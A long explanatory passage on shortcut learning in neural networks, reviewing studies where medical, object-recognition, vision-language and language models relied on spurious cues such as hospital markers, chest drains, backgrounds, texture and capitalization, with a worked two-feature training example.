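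Their positive images were 408 X-rays that an online collection had gathered from websites and figures in scientific papers. Their negative images were the same 112,120 NIH X-rays that Zech and colleagues used. In the pneumonia data, the hospital predicted the label well but not perfectly. Here the source predicted the label every time, so there were no conflict images. Anything that differed between the collections, such as an arrow drawn on a figure, could serve as a shortcut.

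DeGrave and colleagues trained DenseNet-121 for 30 epochs, long enough for the validation AUC to reach its maximum, and kept the model from the epoch where it was highest. The validation images came from the same two collections as the training images, so selecting the model this way did not protect against the shortcut.

The network performed well on new images from the same sources. The researchers then tested it on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain and reported that it lost half of its predictive performance. They also trained networks on the Spanish images, where they had expected fewer shortcuts because the positive and negative images came from the same region and a single research team had published both. These networks also performed well on images from their own source and poorly on images from elsewhere. The negative Spanish images came from one hospital and the positive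 ones from several, over different periods, and these differences were apparently enough for the networks to learn shortcuts.

A drop on external images can have other causes, and the researchers checked some of them:

- A network with millions of weights might be more prone to learning spurious correlations. They tried a simpler convolutional network and a logistic regression, and the gap was no smaller.
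- The main network learned to recognise 14 other conditions at the same time as COVID-19. Training for COVID-19 alone didn't help.
- The labels might mean different things. X-rays in scientific papers are likely to show visible disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and an infected person can have a normal X-ray. The researchers relabelled the Spanish images so that only those where a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 counted as positive. The gap remained.

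That leaves shortcuts as the best explanation, but it doesn't identify them. To look for them, DeGrave and colleagues made saliency maps and trained a second kind of network to redraw negative X-rays to resemble positive ones, and positive X-rays to resemble negative ones. Both methods highlighted the lungs, but also laterality markers, the edges of the image and the position of the shoulders.

They then tested the markers directly by swapping them between a positive and a negative X-ray. If the network's output depended only on the lungs, the swap should make little difference. Because pasting anything into an image can change the output, the researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size as a control.

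Swapping the two X-rays' markers divided the positive image's odds of COVID-19 by about 280 (a log-odds drop of 5.63) and multiplied the negative image's odds by about a million (a log-odds rise of 13.85). None of the 1,000 random patches lowered the positive image's score more than the swap did, and only four raised the negative image's score more. The researchers also moved the shoulders of a negative X-ray to the top corners, where they tended to be in the positive images. This multiplied the odds of COVID-19 by about 700, far more than most random patches did.

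This is stronger evidence than the external test, because the patient's lungs stayed the same and only the suspected cue changed. The figures come from individual images, though, so they show that a marker can change the network's prediction but not how much of its accuracy came from markers. The redrawn X-rays also had cloudier or clearer lungs, as a radiologist would expect, so a network could have learned something about the disease too. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of the performance. Part of their reasoning is that some shortcuts, such as the patient's sex, may also work at new hospitals.

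### Hip fractures in matched patients

An external test needs images from another hospital. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) found a way to break the correlations using images from the same hospital. They collected 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, 3% of which showed a fracture, along with records of the patients and of how staff had handled each X-ray.

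A network trained on hip X-rays detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. Networks of the same kind also predicted all 19 other variables the researchers tested, including the scanner model (AUC 1.00) and whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority (0.79). Many of these variables helped predict fractures. A model given only facts such as the scanner and the order's priority, without the X-ray, predicted fractures better than the image network did, with an AUC of 0.89. Adding the image didn't improve the result.

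To find out how much the image network depended on such facts, the researchers changed the test set by pairing each of its 207 fracture images with a fracture-free image from a patient who was as similar as possible. If both patients are 80 years old, have recently fallen and were imaged on the same scanner, the network has to rely on something else to tell them apart, such as the fracture.

With randomly chosen comparison images, the AUC was 0.77. Matching on age and sex left it at 0.76. When the researchers also matched on body mass index, pain and recent falls, it fell to 0.67. When they added hospital variables, such as the scanner, to the matching, it fell to 0.52 (confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58), and the network could no longer distinguish a broken hip from an intact one better than chance. Matching on age and sex alone, probably the first check most people would make, would not have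 revealed the problem.

Matching can make a test harder even for a network that detects fractures, because an old, frail patient without a fracture may have an X-ray that is difficult to read. But such a network should still do better than chance.

Another objection is that this network had little opportunity to learn what a fracture looks like. To save time, the researchers shrank every X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels, ran it through a network trained on everyday photographs, and reduced the output to ten numbers. They trained only a simple classifier on those numbers, with 572 fracture images. A thin crack could easily be lost in this process, while the scanner was the largest source of variation between the images. So the study shows what a network can use instead when the intended feature is hard to detect, but it isn't a fair estimate of how well a carefully built fracture detector would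 do.

Badgeley and colleagues also tested a hip-fracture network that Gale and colleagues had trained on X-rays from emergency patients in Adelaide, Australia. Its AUC was 0.99 both on randomly chosen comparison images and on fully matched ones. The Adelaide data had about twice as many training images as the New York data and a much higher share of fractures (12%), and people had checked some of the labels. One network found the hip joint and cropped the picture around it, which removed the corners where markers usually are. A second network examined the crop at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, a higher resolution that preserves small cracks. The Adelaide records contained fewer variables to match on, so the test was less demanding than the one in New York. Still, this is decent evidence that a medical network can learn the disease, and that the choice of images and the network's design both matter.

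### Cues that come from treatment

Some shortcuts come from a patient's treatment rather than from the hospital or scanner that produced the image. A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain to let the air out. The tube is much easier to see on an X-ray than the thin edge of a collapsed lung.

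*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) studied a DenseNet-121 that Zech had trained on the NIH X-rays. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, looked through its mistakes and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed were in patients without a drain. He then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set as having a drain or not, and 80% had one.

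The network's overall AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87, in line with earlier published results for this kind of network. It was 0.94 for patients with chest drains and 0.77 for those without. Patients with drains are already being treated, so a correct answer is of little use to them. An untreated pneumothorax can kill, and the network performed much worse on those cases than it did overall.

In hidden stratification, a single label covers several groups of patients, and nobody has recorded which group each patient belongs to. A network's average performance can then look fine if it does well on the largest group. This can happen even when the network hasn't learned a shortcut. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that the Adelaide hip network caught 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones.

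The gap of 0.17 between the two pneumothorax groups doesn't prove that the network used the drains. The researchers compared different patients instead of removing drains from the images, so the groups may also have differed in other ways, such as the size of the pneumothorax. But a drain is an obvious cue, and four out of five positive cases had one, so the network probably used it.

A radiologist found the problem by noticing a pattern among the errors. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried to automate this step. They grouped the pneumothorax images by the network's internal activations and compared error rates between groups. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error group and 84% of those in the low-error group, so a person reviewing the two groups would have had a good chance of spotting the drains. The method helped much less on a collection of bone X-rays, where the high-error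 and low-error groups contained similar proportions of the subtypes the researchers had labelled.

This shortcut might also work on external images, because many hospitals treat pneumothorax with drains. Zech and colleagues had already warned that such a network could give an emergency department the wrong answer for newly arrived patients, who don't have a drain yet.

Ink can cause a similar problem for networks that detect skin cancer. Surgeons often draw on the skin around a lesion before they remove it, and they have more reason to remove lesions that look dangerous. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), Winkler, Fink and colleagues tested how violet surgical ink affected a melanoma network, using three sets of images, each showing 130 lesions. The markings raised the network's melanoma scores, according to Healio's *Avoid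 skin markings in dermoscopic images* (2019), a news report on the study. As a result, the share of harmless moles that the network correctly cleared fell significantly.

The network that Winkler and colleagues tested was already approved as a medical device in Europe, so the problem extends beyond experimental systems. Ink on a harmless mole can lead to unnecessary surgery, whereas a network that relies on drains may miss a dangerous condition when there is no drain.

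### Knee X-rays and beer

A network trained to detect pneumonia or fractures may have learned some signs of the condition along with the shortcut. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) avoided this ambiguity with a task that no doctor would consider possible. They trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether a patient avoided refried beans or beer. They used more than 25,000 X-rays from a long-running American study of osteoarthritis, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*.

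*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, a 2026 article about the language people use to describe AI, calls the networks' accuracy moderate. Hill and colleagues say the result was not due to chance, but they do not think that knees contain a hidden truth about beans or beer.

An earlier paper from the same group, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (2024), suggests how this could work. Koback, Hill and colleagues found that a network could identify, with over 95% accuracy, which clinical centre had taken a knee X-ray, and that the patients differed between centres. If people near one centre eat more refried beans than people near another, a network can guess a patient's diet by recognising the centre from the image. It may also use patient traits such as sex, which is associated with both knee size and beer drinking.

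A validation curve exposes networks trained on random labels, like those of Zhang and colleagues, but it wouldn't expose networks that predict diet from X-rays. Diet is correlated with other things that leave traces in an X-ray, and these correlations also hold in the held-out images. A validation curve for beer drinking can therefore rise above chance and level off, even though the image contains no intended feature for the network to find. If the task were plausible, such as predicting which patients will need a knee replacement, the same curve would probably convince many readers that the network had learned the intended features.

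Dartmouth Health, where the researchers work, says their attempts to remove the shortcuts were only marginally successful because the networks would pick up other patterns in the data instead. One network could even learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken. This fits the 2018 finding by Zech and colleagues that most regions of an X-ray were enough to identify the hospital, so covering one marker leaves any unnoticed cues in place.

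### Newer networks

Most of the networks above are small by current standards. Developers of medical AI now often start from a foundation model, a large network trained once on a very big collection of images and then adapted to many tasks. A shortcut in such a model could pass to every tool built on it. But more varied training data might make a shortcut less reliable, and the model less likely to learn it, so results from 2018 to 2020 may not hold for these models.

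Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *ShortKit-ML*, looked for traces of patients' sex, age and race in the internal representations of seven networks, including the medical foundation models RAD-DINO and MedSigLIP. They ran 13 detection methods on 2,000 chest X-rays. Three methods always gave false alarms on artificial data that contained no shortcut, so their results are best ignored. Of the other ten, three to five detected sex, and three or four detected age and race. On a second collection, with four networks, only two or three methods detected sex, and two detected age and race.

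The information seems to be present in current models, though fewer than half of the usable methods found it in most cases. Like the finding that a network could identify the hospital, this shows that a shortcut is available, but not whether a diagnosis that uses the representation depends on it. Age can also be medically relevant, so some of this information may belong in the representation.

Tests that alter the image give more direct evidence of what a network uses. In 2025, *Mask of Truth* reported strong signs that convolutional networks relied on irrelevant regions of chest X-rays, although the same performance test found no sign of a shortcut in glaucoma images. *RoentMod*, a 2026 paper about a program that adds diseases to chest X-rays, found that adding one disease made existing networks, including foundation models, give higher scores to others. Some of those diseases occur together,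 so a higher score could be a reasonable guess about the patient, but it is a poor reading of the image if the second disease isn't visible there.

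## What have object-recognition networks learned instead of the object?

It is easier to find out which part of a picture a network uses when the picture shows an everyday object than when it is a medical image. Recognizing pneumonia in an X-ray takes a specialist, but almost anyone can recognize a horse in a photograph, even after researchers paste it onto a beach or give it another animal's skin.

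### Familiar animals in new places

Biologists monitor wildlife with camera traps, fixed cameras that take a picture when something warm or moving passes. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) used such pictures to test whether networks recognise animals in unfamiliar places. The background at each camera hardly changes, and each location has its own mix of species, so a network could use the background to guess the animal.

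They chose 20 locations in the American Southwest, with 57,868 images and 15 classes of animal. They took a convolutional network already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on images from ten of the locations, using only pictures from even-numbered days. They then tested it on pictures from the same ten locations on odd-numbered days, and on pictures from nine new locations. These are the error rates:

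| | Same locations | New locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Image cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |
| Cropped, counting a burst of pictures as right if any one is | 5.5% | 12.1% |

Testing the network only at familiar locations would have underestimated its errors at new ones by more than half. Beery and colleagues do not think the mix of species explains the difference in errors, because the overall mix was similar in the two test sets.

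The experiment shows that accuracy depended on the location, but not that the network looked at the scenery instead of the animal. In the second row, cropping removed most of the scenery and roughly halved both error rates, but the network still made more than twice as many errors at new locations. That gap could come from the background left in the crops or from differences in lighting, camera or viewing angle, and the experiment doesn't separate these. *WildIng* (2026) combines these pictures with others from the African savanna to study how well networks perform in a new region.

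### Objects on the wrong background

In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues separated objects from backgrounds more directly. They sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, with 5,045 training images and 450 test images in each. They then made versions with the object removed or pasted onto the background of another photograph.

Networks trained only on backgrounds were right about 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 11% by chance, so backgrounds do predict the class. But these networks had nothing else to learn from, so the result doesn't show whether networks trained on ordinary images rely on backgrounds.

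The researchers trained networks on ordinary photographs and tested them on two sets of images in which the object had been pasted onto a new background. In one set, the background came from a photograph of the same class, so a dog might stand where another dog had stood. In the other, it came from a random class. Pasting leaves visible flaws in both sets, so the difference in accuracy between them should come from the background's class. ResNet-50 was right on 96.3% of the original photographs, 89.9% of those with a background from the same class, and 75.6% of those with a random background. Changing the background's class therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points, even though the object was still in the picture.

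The drop was only 6 points for a ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet. Xiao and colleagues checked whether the larger number of images or the finer classes could explain the smaller drop, but found no evidence for either and left the question open.

More accurate networks were also less affected by misleading backgrounds. Among those trained on the nine classes, a random background lowered accuracy by 22 points for the least accurate network and by 13 for the most accurate. But the most accurate network was better at identifying the class from the background alone (45.7% against 41.5%). A network can apparently get more information from the background and still be less likely to classify by it when the object indicates a different class.

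Two other results from this study can make networks seem more dependent on backgrounds than they are. For 87.5% of the objects, the researchers found at least one background that made a network answer with the background's class. But they searched for the worst background for each object, and most backgrounds were much less harmful. They also estimate that, for about 35% of the images, networks needed the background to get the right answer. They counted an image as needing its background if the network failed on a pasted version, so flaws from the pasting probably inflate the figure.

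Training on random backgrounds mostly removed the network's dependence on backgrounds. It raised accuracy on images with random backgrounds by 17.3 points but lowered accuracy on the original photographs. An engineer comparing the two networks by ordinary validation accuracy would have chosen the one that relied more on backgrounds.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

Objects themselves offer several cues, such as an elephant's outline and its grey, wrinkled skin. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested which of these cues networks follow.

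They used a program that redraws one picture in the visual style of another to make 1,280 conflict images, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. The original objects and textures were all ones that the four networks in the study could classify correctly on their own. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then chose one of 16 categories. The instructions did not mention shape or texture. Counting only answers that matched one of the two cues, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The networks mostly chose the texture:

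| | Answers by shape | Answers by texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Many answers matched neither cue, because some images were difficult for both people and networks. The result applies to convolutional networks designed between 2012 and 2015, and larger models with other designs may behave differently.

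The same study suggests why these networks could do so well on ImageNet without relying much on shape. A network restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which are too small to show the shape of most objects, had the right label among its five best guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet images. An unrestricted ResNet-50 did so for 92.9%.

To make texture useless, the researchers repainted every ImageNet image in the style of a randomly chosen painting. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images followed shape in 81% of its answers to the conflict images. On repainted test images, the restricted network's score dropped to 10.0%, so the repainting had removed most of the small-scale cues. The preference for texture therefore came largely from the training images, and the same network design could learn shape. After training on both kinds of image and then again on ordinary ones, ResNet-50 scored 76.7%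 on ImageNet, compared with 76.1% with ordinary training.

Texture is a less obvious shortcut than grass or water, because an elephant's skin is part of the elephant. If the designers only want the network to label ordinary photographs correctly, texture may be good enough. It becomes a shortcut if they also expect the network to recognise a statue or a line drawing of an elephant.

### Copyright tags and blue borders

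Some of the cues that image classifiers can learn have nothing to do with the scene. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two systems trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other was an older type of classifier based on Fisher vectors, which are statistical summaries of small image patches. Both were accurate on the test images.

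About a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag in the corner naming their source. Researchers had used the collection for years without noticing the tag. Saliency maps showed that the older Fisher vector classifier relied mainly on it, while the neural network used the horse and rider. Cutting off the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's answer but hardly affected the network's. Adding the tag to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from car to horse.

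A different kind of model relied on the copyright tag, but the neural network also had a shortcut. It accepted only square images, so the researchers filled in the borders of other pictures. On pictures of aeroplanes, these borders were mostly plain blue, and the network used them to recognise the class. Changing how the borders were filled strongly affected its output. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they inspected the saliency maps by hand, and found it only after a program sorted the maps into groups.

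### Waterbirds

The imaginary bird photographs in the worked example resemble a real benchmark called Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by placing birds from one collection of photographs onto backgrounds from another. Each image shows a waterbird or a landbird on a water or land background, which gives four groups. Most of the 4,795 training images show a bird on the matching background, and only 56 show a waterbird on land.

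The test set has 5,794 images, according to *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023), and about half of them are conflict images. This lets researchers measure accuracy separately in each of the four groups. The lowest of these four accuracies is the worst-group accuracy.

Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with the usual goal of minimising average loss. They trained it once with standard settings until it fitted the training images, once with a much stronger penalty on large weights, and once with standard settings but far fewer epochs. The average test accuracy below is for images in the same proportions as the training data.

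| Ordinary training | Average accuracy, test | Worst-group accuracy, training | Worst-group accuracy, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3% | 100% | 60.0% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Stopped early | 93.8% | 7.1% | 6.7% |

All three networks look good on average, because waterbirds on land are only 1.2% of the training images and hardly affect it.

The first row shows that separate curves for each group can miss the failure on new images if they use training images. The network classified every training image in every group correctly, so all four curves would have ended at 100%. It had fitted the few conflict images without learning a rule that worked on new ones.

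The other two rows are more surprising, because engineers use both measures to prevent overfitting. Here the measures stopped the network from memorising the rare images, and it relied even more on the background. The early-stopped network's average accuracy was only 3.5 points lower than the fully trained network's, but its worst-group accuracy was 53 points lower.

Sagawa and colleagues also trained networks to minimise the loss of whichever group was doing worst at the time:

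L = max over groups *g* of (average loss in group *g*)

With the strong penalty on large weights, the new loss raised worst-group accuracy on test images to 84.6%, with an average of 96.6%, so most of the birds must have been recognisable. But the loss needs a background label for every training image. Retraining only a network's last layer on balanced images can also help.

Waterbirds is artificial, and its backgrounds are unusually good predictors, but the same gap appears in photographs that aren't composites. A ResNet-50 trained to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities had an average accuracy of 94.8% but only 41.1% in its worst group. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men, so blond hair was correlated with being a woman. Researchers still use both datasets. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that a network trained in the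 ordinary way often relied on hair colour or the background, and that adding language guidance during training improved its results.

### Telling image collections apart

The medical networks could identify the hospital that had taken an X-ray. Years earlier, in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), Torralba and Efros had found the same thing in collections of everyday photographs. They took 1,000 images from each of 12 popular collections and trained a simple classifier, not a neural network, to identify which collection an image came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% by chance.

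Some of this was to be expected, because some collections had more city streets and others more single objects. So the researchers repeated the test using only cropped pictures of cars from five collections. The classifier was still right 61% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. One collection tended to show cars from the side, and another had many racing cars.

These differences affected recognition too. A car classifier trained on one collection had an average precision of 53.4% on new images from that collection and 27.5% on images from the others. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks images with a car above images without one. Torralba and Efros note that the collections may also define categories differently, so shortcuts need not explain the whole drop.

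Since then, researchers have built far larger collections, partly to make them more representative. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with three of these, YFCC, CC and DataComp, which contain between 12 million and a billion images from the internet. They trained a network on a million images from each collection and tested it on 10,000 others from each. The network identified the right collection 84.7% of the time, where chance would give 33.3%. Twenty machine-learning researchers who could browse the training images for as long as they liked averaged 45.4%.

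One possible explanation is that each collection compresses its files differently, leaving traces that people can't see. To test this, Liu and He blurred the images, added noise or shrank them before training and testing. Accuracy was still 68.4% at 32 by 32 pixels, so such traces can't be the main explanation. As a control, they randomly divided images from a single collection into three groups. A network could memorise which group each image belonged to if there were few enough images, but it did no better than chance on new ones. The real collections must therefore differ in ways that carry over to new images. Some differences are visible, such as DataComp's many products on white backgrounds, but Liu and He say most remain unclear.

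Recognising an image's source helps a network only if the source also predicts the label, as it did with the COVID-19 X-rays. According to *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026), researchers in many fields now use this kind of test to check for bias, including in 15 collections of brain scans.

### Do large pretrained models escape?

Most of the networks above learned from a single collection with a fixed list of labels. Vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, learn from far more varied material. A cue that works in one collection may fail in another, so these models might depend less on shortcuts.

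Large vision-language models still associate objects with their usual surroundings. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) showed a model pictures of an object's usual surroundings without the object. The model reported the absent object in 56% to 65% of cases. Further training to weaken these associations reduced the share to between 12% and 23%. *SPELUNKA* (2026) points out that such tests are difficult because nobody knows in advance all the associations a model has learned.

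Text is another source of shortcuts for these models, because the wording of a question can give away the answer. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested leading models of the time on multiple-choice medical questions, with and without their images. On questions from the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM), removing the images lowered GPT-5's accuracy only from 80.9% to 67.6%.

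That result alone does not prove a fault, because many of the questions describe the patient's symptoms, and a good doctor could often work out the diagnosis from the description. So the researchers selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians judged impossible to answer without the image. Guessing among the five options would give 20% accuracy.

| | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% |
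| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4% | 37.1% |
| OpenAI o3 | 61.7% | 37.7% |

Without the images, GPT-5 got 66 of the 175 questions right, compared with the 35 expected from guessing. GPT-4o, an older model, got only 6 right (3.4%), mainly because it often refused to answer. A ranking by accuracy would put GPT-4o last, even though refusing is the sensible response when the image is missing.

GPT-5 may have done well because it had seen some of these questions in training, or because some diagnoses are more common than others. Gu and colleagues replaced the four wrong options with options from other questions, and GPT-5's accuracy without the images fell to 20.0%, exactly chance. The question was often just "What is the diagnosis?", so GPT-5 had little besides the options to base its answer on. The result doesn't show whether GPT-5 remembered sets of options or eliminated the unlikely ones, but either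 would be a shortcut.

A model that can answer without an image may still use the image when it has one. *Mirage Probes* (2026) makes this point about such comparisons, and GPT-5 did gain 29 points from the images. To test how the models used images, Gu and colleagues took 40 questions and replaced each image with what was in effect a conflict image, which matched a wrong option and so made that option the right one. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. The researchers acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to interpret. Even so, the models often failed to change their answer when the evidence changed, though accuracy of around 50% means they were clearly using the images some of the time.

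Gu and colleagues also found that newer models did better than older ones under the stricter conditions, so the rise in scores reflects some real progress. But work from 2026 suggests that the problem persists. In *MIRAGE*, Asadi and colleagues (2026) found that leading models describe images they were never given, sometimes including signs of disease. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that in three benchmarks, at least one leading model answered three quarters of the questions correctly without the images. Scores fell markedly when Asadi and colleagues told the models there was no image and asked them to guess.

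*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* trained ten models to refuse to answer when the image is blank or unrelated to the question. The share of unsupported answers fell from 45–88% to 3–18%, but the models also began to refuse some questions with a valid image. Most remaining failures involved an image of the right kind that wasn't the one the question was about.

Adapting a large model to a new task can also give it a new shortcut. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, trained Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta, to decide whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. When trained on ordinary sentences, it was right 93.2% of the time. Singh then put negative sentences in capitals and positive ones in lower case in 99% of the training examples. The model was almost always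 right on new sentences that followed this pattern, but its accuracy on clean text was 49.0%, about chance. It had learned to rely on capitalization, even though it could easily have learned the task itself.

The size of the fall depends on the experimental setup, and Singh used only one random seed. In a separate experiment with 10,000 training examples and the same 99% pattern, Llama was right on 69.6% of clean sentences. With a 90% pattern, the accuracy gap between patterned and clean sentences was 14.4 points. Word overlap between two sentences, a more natural shortcut that had misled the BERT models, also reduced accuracy less. When 99% of training examples fitted that shortcut, Llama scored 95.8% on examples that fitted it and 81.1% on a balanced set.

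### Is context a legitimate cue?

One may object that using the background is not a mistake. Water behind a bird is evidence that it is a waterbird. People use context too, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge, citing research on human vision. If a photograph shows a brown blur on a lake, "duck" is a better guess than "sparrow", and a network that did not use the lake would make more errors.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, take this further. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number. If the label *y* is either +1 or −1, a feature is useful when it tends to have the same sign as the label:

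average of y × f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ above zero

A useful feature is robust if it stays useful when someone makes small changes to each image, chosen to do as much harm as possible. Many useful features are not robust, and people usually can't see them.

Ilyas and colleagues showed that networks can learn from such features. They altered the pixels of photographs so slightly that a person would barely notice, but enough to change a trained network's answer, for example from "dog" to "cat". They labelled the altered pictures with these new answers and trained a second network on them. Nearly all the labels look wrong to a person, as they did when Zhang and colleagues shuffled them, but the second network did well on ordinary test images with correct labels. The patterns added to the dog pictures must therefore also occur in real pictures of cats and help to identify them. Ilyas and colleagues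 conclude that, to a classifier, a tail or ears are no more natural than any other pattern that predicts the label equally well.

Later work qualifies this without overturning it. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some alterations fool a network through flaws in its particular weights, a possibility Ilyas and colleagues had left open. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments in which people shown certain altered images agreed with the machine's label more often than chance, so the patterns are sometimes visible to people.

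If backgrounds, textures and invisible patterns all count as features, we can infer even less from a good validation curve about what a network has learned. Usefulness is also measured as an average over a particular distribution of images, so a useful feature may stop being useful on images from another hospital or forest.

Context should change a network's answer mainly when the object is unclear. In the worked example, the background favours the matching kind of bird by 19 to 1. Suppose a duck is so clearly visible that the bird itself favours "water bird" by 1,000 to 1. If the duck is in a forest, and the two pieces of evidence are independent, the odds fall to about 53 to 1. A network that weighed both cues correctly would still answer "water bird" with 98% confidence.

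The Waterbirds networks seem to have relied on the background more than they needed to, since a network of the same design could recognise many more birds in its worst group when trained with a different loss. Some of the errors may still have been reasonable guesses, because waterbirds on land were so rare in the training data. In the experiment with conflicting shapes and textures, people and networks saw the same images, and people nearly always went by shape.

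A network that identifies animals partly by their location may be good enough, depending on what people use it for. Location helps when biologists count animals at their existing cameras, because most species will stay where they were. But if they want to know whether a species has spread to a new valley, relying on location will make the network less likely to recognize the species there.

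## Why do networks take shortcuts, and do they still learn the intended feature?

The equal-loss argument explains why ordinary training need not stop a network from learning a shortcut, but not why networks so often rely on one. The Waterbirds networks did so even though the birds alone were enough to label most of the pictures. A model small enough to calculate by hand shows part of the reason.

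### A model with two features

Suppose every image has a label *y*, which is +1 or −1, and only two features. The intended feature has a size of 1 and always has the same sign as the label. The shortcut has a size of 3 and has the right sign on 95% of images. A larger size could mean, for instance, that the background covers more pixels than the bird in front of it. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results:

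score = w₁ × intended feature + w₂ × shortcut

The model outputs +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. The loss on an image is the cross-entropy, ln(1 + e^(−y × score)).

At each step, training changes a weight by the learning rate times the average of (1 − p) × y × feature, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct label. Both weights start at zero, so *p* is ½ for every image, and the averages for the first step are:

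- intended feature: ½ × 1 = 0.5
- shortcut: ½ × (0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 3) = 1.35

The shortcut is less reliable, but it gets 2.7 times as much weight because it is larger. Its size counts again when the model multiplies each weight by the feature's size to calculate the score, so the shortcut contributes 8.1 times as much as the intended feature. On a conflict image, the two contributions have opposite signs, so after one step the model gets every conflict image wrong.

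With a learning rate of 0.1, training continues like this:

| Step | Contribution of intended feature | Contribution of shortcut | Probability of correct label, conflict images | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 41% | 0.51 | 95% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 18% | 0.20 | 95% |
| 50 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 16% | 0.14 | 95% |
| About 230 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 50% | 0.06 | about to reach 100% |

The correction is slow because of the factor (1 − p). Once the model is confident in the correct label for an image, that image hardly changes the weights. By step 50, the model gives the correct label a probability of about 95% on images where the features agree, so each of those images has less than a tenth of its original influence. Each conflict image still has a lot of influence, but conflict images are only 5% of the data. The weight on the intended feature is still growing, but at about a sixth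 of its initial speed. Without the shortcut, the intended feature would have contributed 1.5 to the score by step 50, about twice what it contributes with the shortcut.

In this model, training for longer solves the problem. The conflict images keep pushing the network toward the intended feature, which overtakes the shortcut after about 230 steps. An engineer who stopped training when accuracy levelled off would have stopped long before that. Without conflict images, the shortcut's contribution would stay nine times as large as the intended feature's, however long training lasted.

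### Why the loss can reach zero without fixing the problem

Real images have far more than two features, which gives a network another way to deal with conflict images. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don’t blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, studied a model like the one above, but with 298 added features of random noise unrelated to the label. The intended feature had a size of 1 and was always right, while the shortcut had a size of 10 and was right 90% of the time.

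They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples. It reached 100% training accuracy, and after 50,000 epochs its training loss was around a billionth. On test data where the shortcut was wrong 90% of the time, it classified fewer than 40% of examples correctly. It was right on about 90% of examples when the shortcut agreed with the label, but only about 30% when it disagreed. So training had not corrected the model's reliance on the shortcut, whereas it does in the two-feature model. The linear model had classified most training examples by the shortcut and fitted the rest by their noise.

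Puli and colleagues explain this with the margin, which is y × score. A positive margin means a correct answer, and a larger one means a more confident answer. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so once a linear model classifies every training example correctly, it can always lower the loss by making its weights larger. As the weights grow, their proportions approach those of the max-margin solution, which is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that gives every training example a margin of at least 1.

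Keeping the sum of squared weights small favours large features. To get a margin of 1 from a feature of size 1, the model needs a weight of 1, which squares to 1. With a shortcut of size 10, it needs a weight of only 0.1, which squares to 0.01.

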